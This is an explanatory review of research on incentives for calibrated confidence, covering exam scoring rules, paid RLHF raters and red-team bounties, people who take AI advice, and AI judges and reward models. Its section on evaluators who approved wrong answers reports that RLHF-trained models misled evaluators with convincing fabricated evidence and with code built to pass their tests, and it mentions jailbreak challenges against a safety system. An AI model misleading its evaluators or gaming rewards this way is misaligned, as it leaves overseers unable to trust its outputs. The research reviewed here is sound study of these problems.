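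Some courses in decision analysis go further and ask for a probability for every option. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams of 15 four-option questions scored with the logarithmic rule. A student earns 6.7 points for assigning 100% to the right option, earns nothing for assigning it 25%, and loses about 15.5 points for assigning it 1%. A student who assigns it 0% scores minus infinity and must drop the course or fail. To prevent accidents, students may ask the examiner to replace their zeros with a small number they choose.

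Bickel analyzed 61,800 probabilities from 1,030 students over five semesters. Most were well calibrated, with clear departures at a few points on the scale, including above 90%. But every student took the exam under this rule, so there was no comparison group. The course also taught probability and included weekly quizzes scored the same way, and some students dropped the course after hearing about the grading on the first day. The good calibration could have come from the rule, the practice, the teaching or the kind of student who stayed.

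Even this severe rule didn't protect students from a shared misconception. On one question in an exam that 166 Stanford graduate students took, the class gave the right option an average probability of less than 25% and a wrong option more than twice that. Bickel points out that someone who knew nothing would have done better.

### Rewarding accurate predictions of exam scores

Teachers have also rewarded students for estimating their exam scores accurately. Bröder and colleagues review four such trials. Hacker and others (2008) and Miller and Geraci (2011) offered extra course credit for accurate predictions, but neither found a significant effect on calibration. Callender and others (2016) and Sabater-Grande and others (2023) rewarded accurate estimates of real exam results, and overconfidence fell in both trials.

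In both successful trials, however, overconfidence fell because students did better on the exam, not because they lowered their estimates. As in the example of Ruth reading more carefully for a bonus, the better results provide little evidence that the reward improved anyone's self-knowledge.

Predicting a total score is also a limited test of self-knowledge. A student who correctly predicts 70% may not know which answers she got wrong. To find out whether a reward improves resolution, teachers would need students' confidence in each answer, which certainty-based marking already collects, and a comparison group that rated its confidence without a reward.

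In *Calibration research*, Bol and Hacker describe the evidence on incentives for accurate self-assessment as mixed and call for more work on how to motivate students.

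## Evidence on paid raters and red-teamers of AI systems

Companies that pay people to evaluate AI systems rarely have an answer key, so they usually can't score a rater's certainty the way an examiner can score a student's. They can reward a rater for agreeing with someone else, or test her on the few items whose answers they know, but neither method shows whether her confidence on hard items is justified. Most research on these payments is theoretical, and no published experiment appears to have varied raters' pay and measured their calibration.

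### What raters do and how companies check them

In the usual RLHF task, a rater reads a prompt and two responses from AI models, then picks the response that better meets a criterion in the instructions, such as being more helpful or less likely to cause harm. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer, and then train the AI model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

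The standard form only lets raters pick one of two responses. A rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label, and a rater who cannot follow either response has to guess. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, also lets people declare a tie, but a tie means the responses are equally good, not that the rater doesn't know which is better.

Developers can recover some of the lost information about raters' doubt by collecting several labels for each item. If six out of ten raters prefer the first response, the choice was probably close. However, the split does not show whether any of the raters knew they were guessing, and raters who share a misconception will all agree.

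A common contract combines base pay with a bonus for passing a quality check. The company may have an expert judge a sample of the rater's items again, compare her labels with other people's, or mix in items whose answers it knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that companies otherwise rely on an honor code.

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, and most of these items never have one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *How Humans Help LLMs*. People can legitimately prefer different responses, so there may be no true label. A company also can't judge a rater by the finished model's performance, because it trains the model on her labels together with many other people's and often with AI-generated data.

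The first problem does not affect every item. A computer program either works or it doesn't, and a company could pay an expert to find out, so a Brier score makes sense but is expensive to compute. When a rater judges which of two poems is better, even the meaning of "90% sure" is unclear, unless the rater is predicting something the company can observe, such as which poem most other raters will choose.

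### Paying raters to agree with an expert or themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* studies how a company can detect careless work without true labels. In its model, a rater gives her real preference on a share *η* of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. The company wants to estimate *η* and base her pay on it.

One method is to count how often she agrees with an expert:

Chance of agreement = 1/2 + *c̄η*/2

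Here *c̄* is the average over all items of *c* = 4(*p* − 1/2)(*p*ₑ − 1/2), where *p* is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first response and *p*ₑ is the chance that the expert does. If both chances are 70% on every item, *c̄* is 0.16. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while one who always tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. Telling the two raters apart reliably takes hundreds of checks.

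The same problem appeared in real data. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked items per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. That is 10% to 50% of a week's work for someone who labels 1,000 items a week, so the company might as well pay the expert to do the labeling.

Their alternative is to show the rater some items twice and count how often she repeats her choice:

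Chance of agreement = 1/2 + (1 − *δ*)*η*/2

The term *δ* allows for careful raters who change their minds. If *δ* is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats her choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of items repeats it 86% of the time, and one who chooses at random repeats it half the time. A few dozen repeated items would be enough to distinguish the first rater from the last. The method also works when raters have different tastes, because it compares each rater's choices only with her own earlier ones.

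The paper then compares two ways of basing pay on the agreement rate: a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold, and pay that rises in proportion to agreement. It measures how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it observed carefulness directly. Checking four times as many items cuts this shortfall to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a threshold bonus. More checking makes it easier for a rater to aim just above the threshold and save effort. These results come from proofs and simulations, and the researchers did not pay any raters.

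The model also assumes that careless people answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer response, without reading either, repeats all her choices and earns the full bonus. A careful rater who makes the same mistake both times also earns it. A rater who is torn between the two responses may choose differently the second time and lose money, which gives her a reason to adopt a simple rule or remember her first answer.

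Repeated items can still expose some overconfidence when a right answer exists. If a rater gives two different labels to the same item, at least one must be wrong. Suppose Ruth labels each repeated item twice and contradicts herself on 40% of them. At most 80% of her labels on the repeated items can be right, so if she says she is 90% sure of each one, she is overconfident by at least 10 points. The test can't rule out overconfidence, because a rater who never contradicts herself could have any level of accuracy.

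### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a known answer that a company mixes into a rater's ordinary work. If the rater can't tell which items are golden, she has to take care with all of them to be sure of her bonus.

Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that golden questions should look like the other items and have nearly certain answers. If informed people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer does not show carelessness. They select the items on which a reward model is most certain and suggest that human experts then screen them. They recommend a few tens to a hundred golden questions, since raters can exploit a system with too few.

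They tested the idea with 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these were ordinary-looking items on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added sentence that identified the item as an attention check and named the response to select.

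| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other items, people who passed | Accuracy on other items, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones slightly better than the instructed version did. But each person answered only seven other items, so the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of an item per person and could easily be due to chance. The instructed version was also flawed because the researchers chose the required response at random. Sometimes it was the less safe response, so a rater who followed the main instructions would fail.

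Both groups could earn the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work. It shows only that people who pass two checks tend to do better on other items. Those items were also easy, because the researchers needed clear answers to measure accuracy and so kept only items where a reward model gave the accepted answer more than a 90% chance.

Golden questions of this kind therefore test whether people take care on easy items, and are a poor measure of calibration on hard ones. Suppose Ruth states 90% confidence on every item, and is right on 98% of golden questions and 60% of hard items. She is underconfident by 8 points on the golden questions but overconfident by 30 points on the hard items. An employer who used the golden questions to correct her confidence would raise it, making her errors on hard items look even more certain.

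Another limitation is that the reward model used to choose the questions was trained on earlier raters' choices, so it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer that many of them chose. Unless an expert catches the error, a rater who answers correctly loses her bonus.

### When a rater knows more than her colleagues

Companies can also pay raters for matching one another, which requires neither experts nor known answers. Suppose Iris knows enough chemistry to be 95% sure that a fluent answer is wrong, but she expects 80% of her colleagues to approve it. If she earns 10 cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she expects to earn 8 cents for approving the answer and 2 cents for rejecting it, however sure she is that it is wrong.

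*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among conference reviewers. A reviewer who is paid for agreeing with others, and expects them to accept nearly everything, has a reason to call a weak paper acceptable. Paying people simply for agreeing encourages honesty only if they expect their own view to be more common among others than any alternative.

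Asking for confidence does not solve the problem. If the company applies a proper scoring rule to Iris's stated probability but scores it against a colleague's verdict, she maximizes her expected score by reporting how likely she thinks the colleague is to agree with her. She would say 20%, which is a well-calibrated prediction of her colleagues' verdicts but misleading as a judgment of the chemistry.

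Peer prediction is a family of payment methods that use other people's reports in place of the truth but try to make honesty pay better than conformity. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for comparisons like those in RLHF. It needs three responses, A, B and C, and three raters. Ruth compares A with B, Owen compares C with B, and Petra compares C with A. Ruth's pay then has two parts:

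- She earns a bonus if she and Owen treat B alike, by both choosing it or both rejecting it.
- She pays a penalty if she and Petra treat A differently, with one choosing it and the other rejecting it.

Suppose Ruth prefers A. Her preference is some evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so she might think that Owen will reject B and Petra will choose A, each with a 60% chance. If the bonus and the penalty are 10 cents each, she expects 6 − 4 = 2 cents for choosing A and 4 − 6 = −2 cents for choosing B. If all three raters lazily pick whichever response comes first, Ruth earns the bonus but also pays the penalty, so she nets nothing.

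This removes the reward for empty agreement, but it doesn't necessarily protect a correct minority. Suppose Iris takes Ruth's place, and A is fluent but wrong while B is plain but right. Iris prefers B. If she expects her colleagues to fall for A, she too will think Owen will probably reject B and Petra will probably choose A. She then expects to lose 2 cents by telling the truth and gain 2 cents by choosing A. The proof that honesty pays assumes that a rater's own preference is evidence of what others will prefer, and Iris has good reason to think hers is not.

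*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* shows that a simpler method works under a similar assumption. Raters put several items in order and earn money for each pair that they order the same way as a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague is always more likely to agree than disagree with a rater about a pair, whatever else she knows, then honesty gives her better odds of reaching every level of pay, so it is her best choice even if she dislikes risk. This improves on earlier methods, most of which assume that people care only about average pay. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing method naturally offered such a guarantee without strong assumptions. Yet companies often prefer payments, such as threshold bonuses, for which it is not enough that honesty maximizes average pay.

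Many of these proofs also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the items. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to AI models, calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make the assumption unnecessary.

Neither of the two methods for comparisons and rankings has been tested with paid raters. Their designers used existing data, including a survey of sushi preferences, and in the later paper they also used simulated raters. Sushi preferences are a favorable case because nobody can be wrong about them the way Iris's colleagues are wrong about chemistry.

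### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Raters are most likely to share a mistake when an AI model has learned to produce answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval has this effect. They gave evaluators answers from a model before and after RLHF, without saying which was which, and compared the evaluators' verdicts with known correct answers.

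In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had trained both groups and dropped people who were careless or agreed with the model too readily.

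The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the quick tests that evaluators tended to write.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | All verdicts wrong, before RLHF | All verdicts wrong, after RLHF |
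|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on the programming task. The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. In the first row of the table, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

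The evaluators seem to have worked at least as hard after RLHF as before it. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They failed because the signs they relied on no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The trained reading model's answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments, and the trained programming model's programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

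A larger bonus could not have bought more time on the reading task, because the time limit was fixed. The evaluators already had a reason to be accurate, since they earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programming task paid for confidence as well:

| Rating | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay if 50% sure | Average pay if 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (100%) | $9 | $1 | $5.00 | $6.60 |
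| Fairly sure (75%) | $4 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.40 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Someone who believes her verdict is right with probability *p* expects 1 + 8*p* dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2*p* for saying 75%. Certainty pays more on average whenever *p* is above one-sixth, so it is the best choice even for a pure guess. Saying "unsure" never pays more than saying 75%, even when the verdict is wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule and that they wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%. They warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities.

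After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators approved more wrong programs. Most of the increase was at 75% confidence, although claiming certainty would have paid more on average. The researchers suggest that evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program bug-free. On the reading task, which paid a bonus for correct verdicts, evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence.

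Every evaluator in a task had the same pay scheme, so the study cannot show how pay affected confidence. It does suggest that evaluators who are well calibrated on one model may not stay so when the model changes. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct and evaluators always approve 80% of the correct ones. At the first false-positive rate in the table, 41%, about 66% of the outputs they approve are correct. If the false-positive rate is 65%, only about 55% of approved outputs are correct. An evaluator who had learned to state 66% confidence in her approvals would become 11 points overconfident, even if she kept evaluating outputs in the same way.

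In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (first posted in December 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF caused these results. They trace much of the effect to the training code. The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could judge an argument only by how convincing it sounded. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained saw too little of the passage to work out the answer. On the programming task, the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

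Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. When they gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That pattern did not return when they cut the passages again, so the new model or the new instructions must explain part of the change. They repeated only one of the three training setups and did not run a new study with human evaluators. They accept that RLHF can reward misleading people but think the reported effects are probably inflated.

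The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that many developers cut off long inputs to save computing power.

The critique is strong evidence against treating 24 and 18 points as typical effects of RLHF. But regardless of how the models came to write their answers, paid and screened evaluators approved far more of the wrong ones after the models were trained, and showed no sign of trying less hard.

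### What bounties reward red-teamers for reporting

Red-teamers have an advantage over raters in that other people can often verify their findings. If a red-teamer reports that a model gives dangerous instructions, the company can try to reproduce the failure. It cannot check a report of no failures in the same way. The system may have had no serious flaws, or the red-teamer may have missed one or stopped early.

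The more likely a red-teamer was to find an existing flaw, the more a null result should reassure the company. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw. If a thorough search would find such a flaw 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If a quick search would find it 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. Both searches could produce the same report, and a red-teamer who overestimates her skill will make a weak search sound like a strong one.

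Many motivated people can search for a flaw at length, find none, and still leave considerable doubt about whether one exists. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that could get past a prototype safety system on a whole set of forbidden questions. In early 2025 it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying and none had succeeded. It then tested a later version in a public challenge with several levels, and within about a week four people had passed them all. The system and the participants had both changed, so the second test did not repeat the first. But anyone who had taken the first result as near-proof of safety would have been overconfident about the later version.

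Many software companies and some AI developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. Red-teamers earn nothing for a careful search that finds no flaws, so they have little reason to record what they tried and good reason to leave a well-defended system for an easier one. The company may then receive fewer reports because fewer people are looking. Paying by the hour removes that problem but pays as much for a careless search as for a thorough one.

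Pay per accepted report also encourages weak reports. Suppose a valid report earns *B* dollars, writing one costs *k* dollars' worth of time, and an invalid report carries a penalty of *f* dollars. Someone who thinks her report is valid with probability *p* gains on average by sending it when

*p* > (*k* + *f*)/(*B* + *f*)

If a red-teamer can earn a $1,000 bounty, faces no penalty for being wrong, and spends $50 worth of time writing a report, she should send any report with more than a 5% chance of earning the bounty. If an AI model writes the report and her cost falls to $1, the threshold drops to 0.1%. She may then send reports that are almost certainly wrong even if she isn't overconfident.

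The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. In July 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were low-quality AI-written reports and that only about 5% of all submissions had identified a genuine vulnerability. Volunteers still had to investigate the rest. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports. Stenberg did not object to all use of AI. In 2025 he praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find many real bugs in curl.

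A penalty can also discourage weak reports. In the example above, a $100 penalty would raise the threshold from 0.1% to about 9%. Stenberg discussed charging reporters a fee, refundable if their report proved sound, but thought it too hostile for an open project. Bounty platforms can instead lower a person's reputation score for invalid reports, though this deters only people who plan to keep using the same account.

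A penalty makes people withhold what they doubt but does not prevent confident errors, as with the larger fines in Koriat and Goldsmith's memory experiments. It may also lead a careful person to withhold a report that has a 5% chance of revealing a serious flaw. The company might want that report, because missing such a flaw could cost far more than checking 20 such reports.

Bounties that pay more for serious flaws create a similar problem with claims about severity. Suppose a moderate flaw earns $500 and a severe one earns $5,000. If reviewers wrongly accept an exaggerated claim 5% of the time and otherwise pay the lower amount, a reporter who calls every moderate flaw severe earns an average of $225 more for each one. Reviewers can then learn almost nothing from her rating about how serious she thinks the flaw is.

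Bounty records cannot show whether reporters are well calibrated. If only 5% of reports are valid, the people who sent them may have believed an AI model's output, or they may have known that each report was unlikely to be valid but still worth sending. To tell these apart, a program would have to ask reporters how likely each claim was to be valid. No published study appears to do this for red-teamers, or to compare their confidence in null results with the flaws others later find.

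## Evidence on evaluators who use AI and on AI models as evaluators

Many evaluators now ask an AI model for help, and companies also use AI models as evaluators. In experiments, people who used AI were often very sure of their answers even when the AI was wrong. Paying them for accuracy led some of them to reject bad advice, but studies have not shown that it makes their confidence match their accuracy. AI models are often overconfident too, but developers can train a model directly on the accuracy of its stated confidence, which has produced large improvements in small models.

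### Estimating a score achieved with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people who use AI can tell how well they are doing. In Study 1, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test. They had ChatGPT open beside each question and had to send it at least one message per question. On average, they got 13.0 right and estimated afterward that they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so they would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

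They also rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". Ratings averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The researchers measured resolution by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ratings that carry no information give 0.5, and perfect resolution gives 1. The average was 0.62, and 36 people did no better than chance.

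Perhaps these people had no reason to monitor themselves. In Study 2, the researchers promised new participants extra money if their estimated score came close to their actual score. They analyzed the results of 452 people.

| Study 2 | Right answers out of 20 | Estimated right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 86 | 83 | 0.62 |
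| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 78 | 73 | 0.61 |

The researchers promised both groups the same payment for an accurate estimate, and everyone received the full £0.50 in the end. Because the researchers did not vary the payment, the study cannot isolate its effect. It shows only that people who expected the payment still overestimated their scores by almost 4 points. ChatGPT users overestimated by 3.5 points without the promise in Study 1 and by 3.8 points with it in Study 2, but the researchers recruited participants for the two studies separately.

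Study 2 also complicates the idea that AI makes people overconfident. ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher than people who worked alone and estimated their scores to be 3.5 points higher, so the two groups were about equally overconfident. The comparison may not be entirely fair, though, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked alone but only 5 of the 250 who used ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly.

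Knowing more about AI did not help. In both studies, ChatGPT users who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

Fluent help likely contributes to misplaced confidence by removing the difficulty that normally warns people of an error. If Ruth works through a logic problem alone, she may get stuck, change her mind or find two options equally plausible. If ChatGPT explains clearly why one option is right, she may experience none of this. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and suggests that such shallow use gave them too few cues for judging their confidence.

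The researchers did not test this explanation by varying how people used ChatGPT, and the results for resolution do not clearly support it. If using ChatGPT had hidden useful warning signs, its users should have been worse than the other group at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the two groups did about equally well.

### Paying people who have access to wrong advice

Stronger evidence that AI advice can suppress doubt comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort.

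In the first two experiments, which offered no money for accuracy, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments also varied payment. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and earned nothing for declining. In Studies 2 and 3, people with AI could choose whether to see its advice, while in Study 4 the advice appeared automatically.

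| Result | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2, right | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 2, average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 38 | 76 | 74 |
| Study 3, declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3, right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4, right | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

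Under this scheme, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, paid participants with AI were wrong on 76% of the questions and lost about 6 cents per question. Paid participants without AI lost about half a cent per question.

Payment made people rely less on the AI. In Study 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment. Their accuracy improved in all three experiments, and they declined to answer more often in Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payments accompanied every question. Even then, they declined far less often than unpaid people without AI. Payment raised the rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken this effect.

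Only Study 2 measured confidence. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 30 in confidence and were right 28% of the time, while those with AI averaged 76 and were right 10% of the time. Payment narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in the AI group from about 66 points to about 57, mainly because accuracy rose. The slight drop in confidence could be due to chance.

These results concern advice that is nearly always wrong. If a model is usually right, people have good reason to decline less often, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test how they behave in that case.

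In an experiment reported in 2026, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, along with an optional AI chat that gave a mix of right and wrong advice. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group received neither money for accuracy nor feedback.

Among people who opened the chat, those with pay and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% instead of 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the experiment cannot show which one helped. Feedback alone might have been enough, since it showed people that the chat was sometimes wrong.

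Across both groups, people answered 74% of the puzzles correctly when the advice was right and 38% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not differ significantly between the two cases. Pay and feedback did not reliably change their confidence.

The task may have helped people reject the wrong advice, because they can often check answers to these puzzles, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who has forgotten a film cannot check the AI's answer from memory.

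### Raters with an AI fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to an evaluator's work. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Some also saw output from an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The main comparisons used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least certain, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

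Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. They worked more slowly but were not significantly more accurate overall. Without AI help, raters got 67.3% right without the bonus and 68.9% with it. When they saw search results and quoted evidence, they got 73.3% right without the bonus and 72.4% with it.

The bonus also did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts, although Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which larger incentives reduced this over-reliance. The bonus may have helped unassisted raters with the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but the statistical support is weak (p = 0.049). Every group averaged below 80% on the 280 sentences, so some raters may have thought they could not earn the bonus.

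The form of the AI's help mattered more. Raters who saw only search results and evidence were more accurate than unassisted raters when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79% instead of 71%) and did no worse than them when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when it was right but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Adding its confidence did not prevent this drop in accuracy. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed them.

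The benefits also depended on the raters' skill. Across all the sentences, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75% in the first round of experiments to 83% in the last, after many had gained practice. By then, the evidence no longer helped with the hardest sentences, and showing raters everything the fact-checker produced made them less accurate.

The raters stated their confidence in every rating, but the researchers did not analyze it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the bonus or the evidence improved anyone's calibration.

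Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and others in which this reduced over-reliance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes earlier work in which workers judged more accurately when they had to consider other people's responses in addition to being paid. It adds that the effect of incentives on people who have AI advice remains largely unexplored.

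Collecting people's initial answers also helps researchers separate good reliance on AI from bad. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis, measures how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

### The calibration of AI judges and reward models

Jain and colleagues also used their fact-checker as a judge. It rated each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of usable ratings that agreed with the majority. This confidence matched the judge's accuracy fairly well and separated correct from incorrect ratings well enough to be useful. The 280 least certain sentences made up 15% of the total but contained almost half of the judge's errors.

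The judge could therefore abstain as usefully as Iris does. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers replaced its verdicts on the 280 uncertain sentences with the majority vote of several raters, and to 91.3% when those raters saw the evidence. But the judge was still wrong on roughly 8% of the remaining sentences. Checking whether the model agrees with itself cannot detect an error it makes every time, and the same is true of repeated items for human raters.

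Agreement also differs from the confidence a model states when asked. The best evidence here on stated confidence comes from models that answer questions, not ones that judge other answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested small models from 2023 and 2024. One, a version of Llama 3 trained with RLHF, solved only 11% of a set of school math problems when it had to answer without showing its work, but stated very high confidence in almost every answer.

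Leng and colleagues looked for a cause in reward models, which act as judges during RLHF. They took pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and added a line stating either high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). They picked the numbers at random, so the numbers were unrelated to the answers' quality. The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2, a language model that can serve as one.

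| Comparison | Preference measured | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse answer, no confidence stated | Worse answer | 8% | 25% |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high | Worse answer | 59% | 36% |
| Better answer with high confidence, same answer with low | High confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer with high confidence, same answer with low | High confidence | 87% | 59% |

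Rewarding high confidence in a good answer is reasonable, but both models also rewarded it in the worse answer. A model trained to score well with such a judge would learn to state high confidence whether or not its answer was right. The experiment changed only the stated confidence number, so it does not show that reward models also give higher scores to a confident tone.

It is less clear how much harm this bias does. The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar stated confidence. They write that standard RLHF worsened calibration, but in their results the error fell in 13 of 24 comparisons. Rising accuracy accounts for some of these improvements.

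One of their remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence in better answers and low confidence in worse ones. Another removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the reward:

Reward = *a* + 2(*a* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *a* is the score of the answer alone, *m* is a running average of such scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The formula is linear in *s*, so it favors extreme reports, as the linear scoring rule does.

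The second remedy still produced a lower calibration error than standard RLHF in all 24 comparisons. On a test of common sense, for example, one model's error fell from 0.17 to 0.05. But the model got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as its AUC stayed at 0.58.

### Training with a Brier score

When the right answers are known, developers can train a model with a proper scoring rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

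Reward = *x* − (*q* − *x*)²

Here *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, then

Expected reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

As under the quadratic rule, the model does best by stating a confidence of *p*. Because *p*² grows with *p*, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

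The reward for correct answers is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could score highest by giving obviously wrong answers with zero confidence. Such an answer would score 0, while a calibrated model's expected score for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would be −0.21. A logarithmic penalty would bring this problem back even with the reward for correct answers, because the penalty has no limit. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, a calibrated model's expected score would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is still below 0.

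Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
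| Same kind of question, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Same kind of question, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same kind of question, AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other questions, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other questions, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other questions, AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

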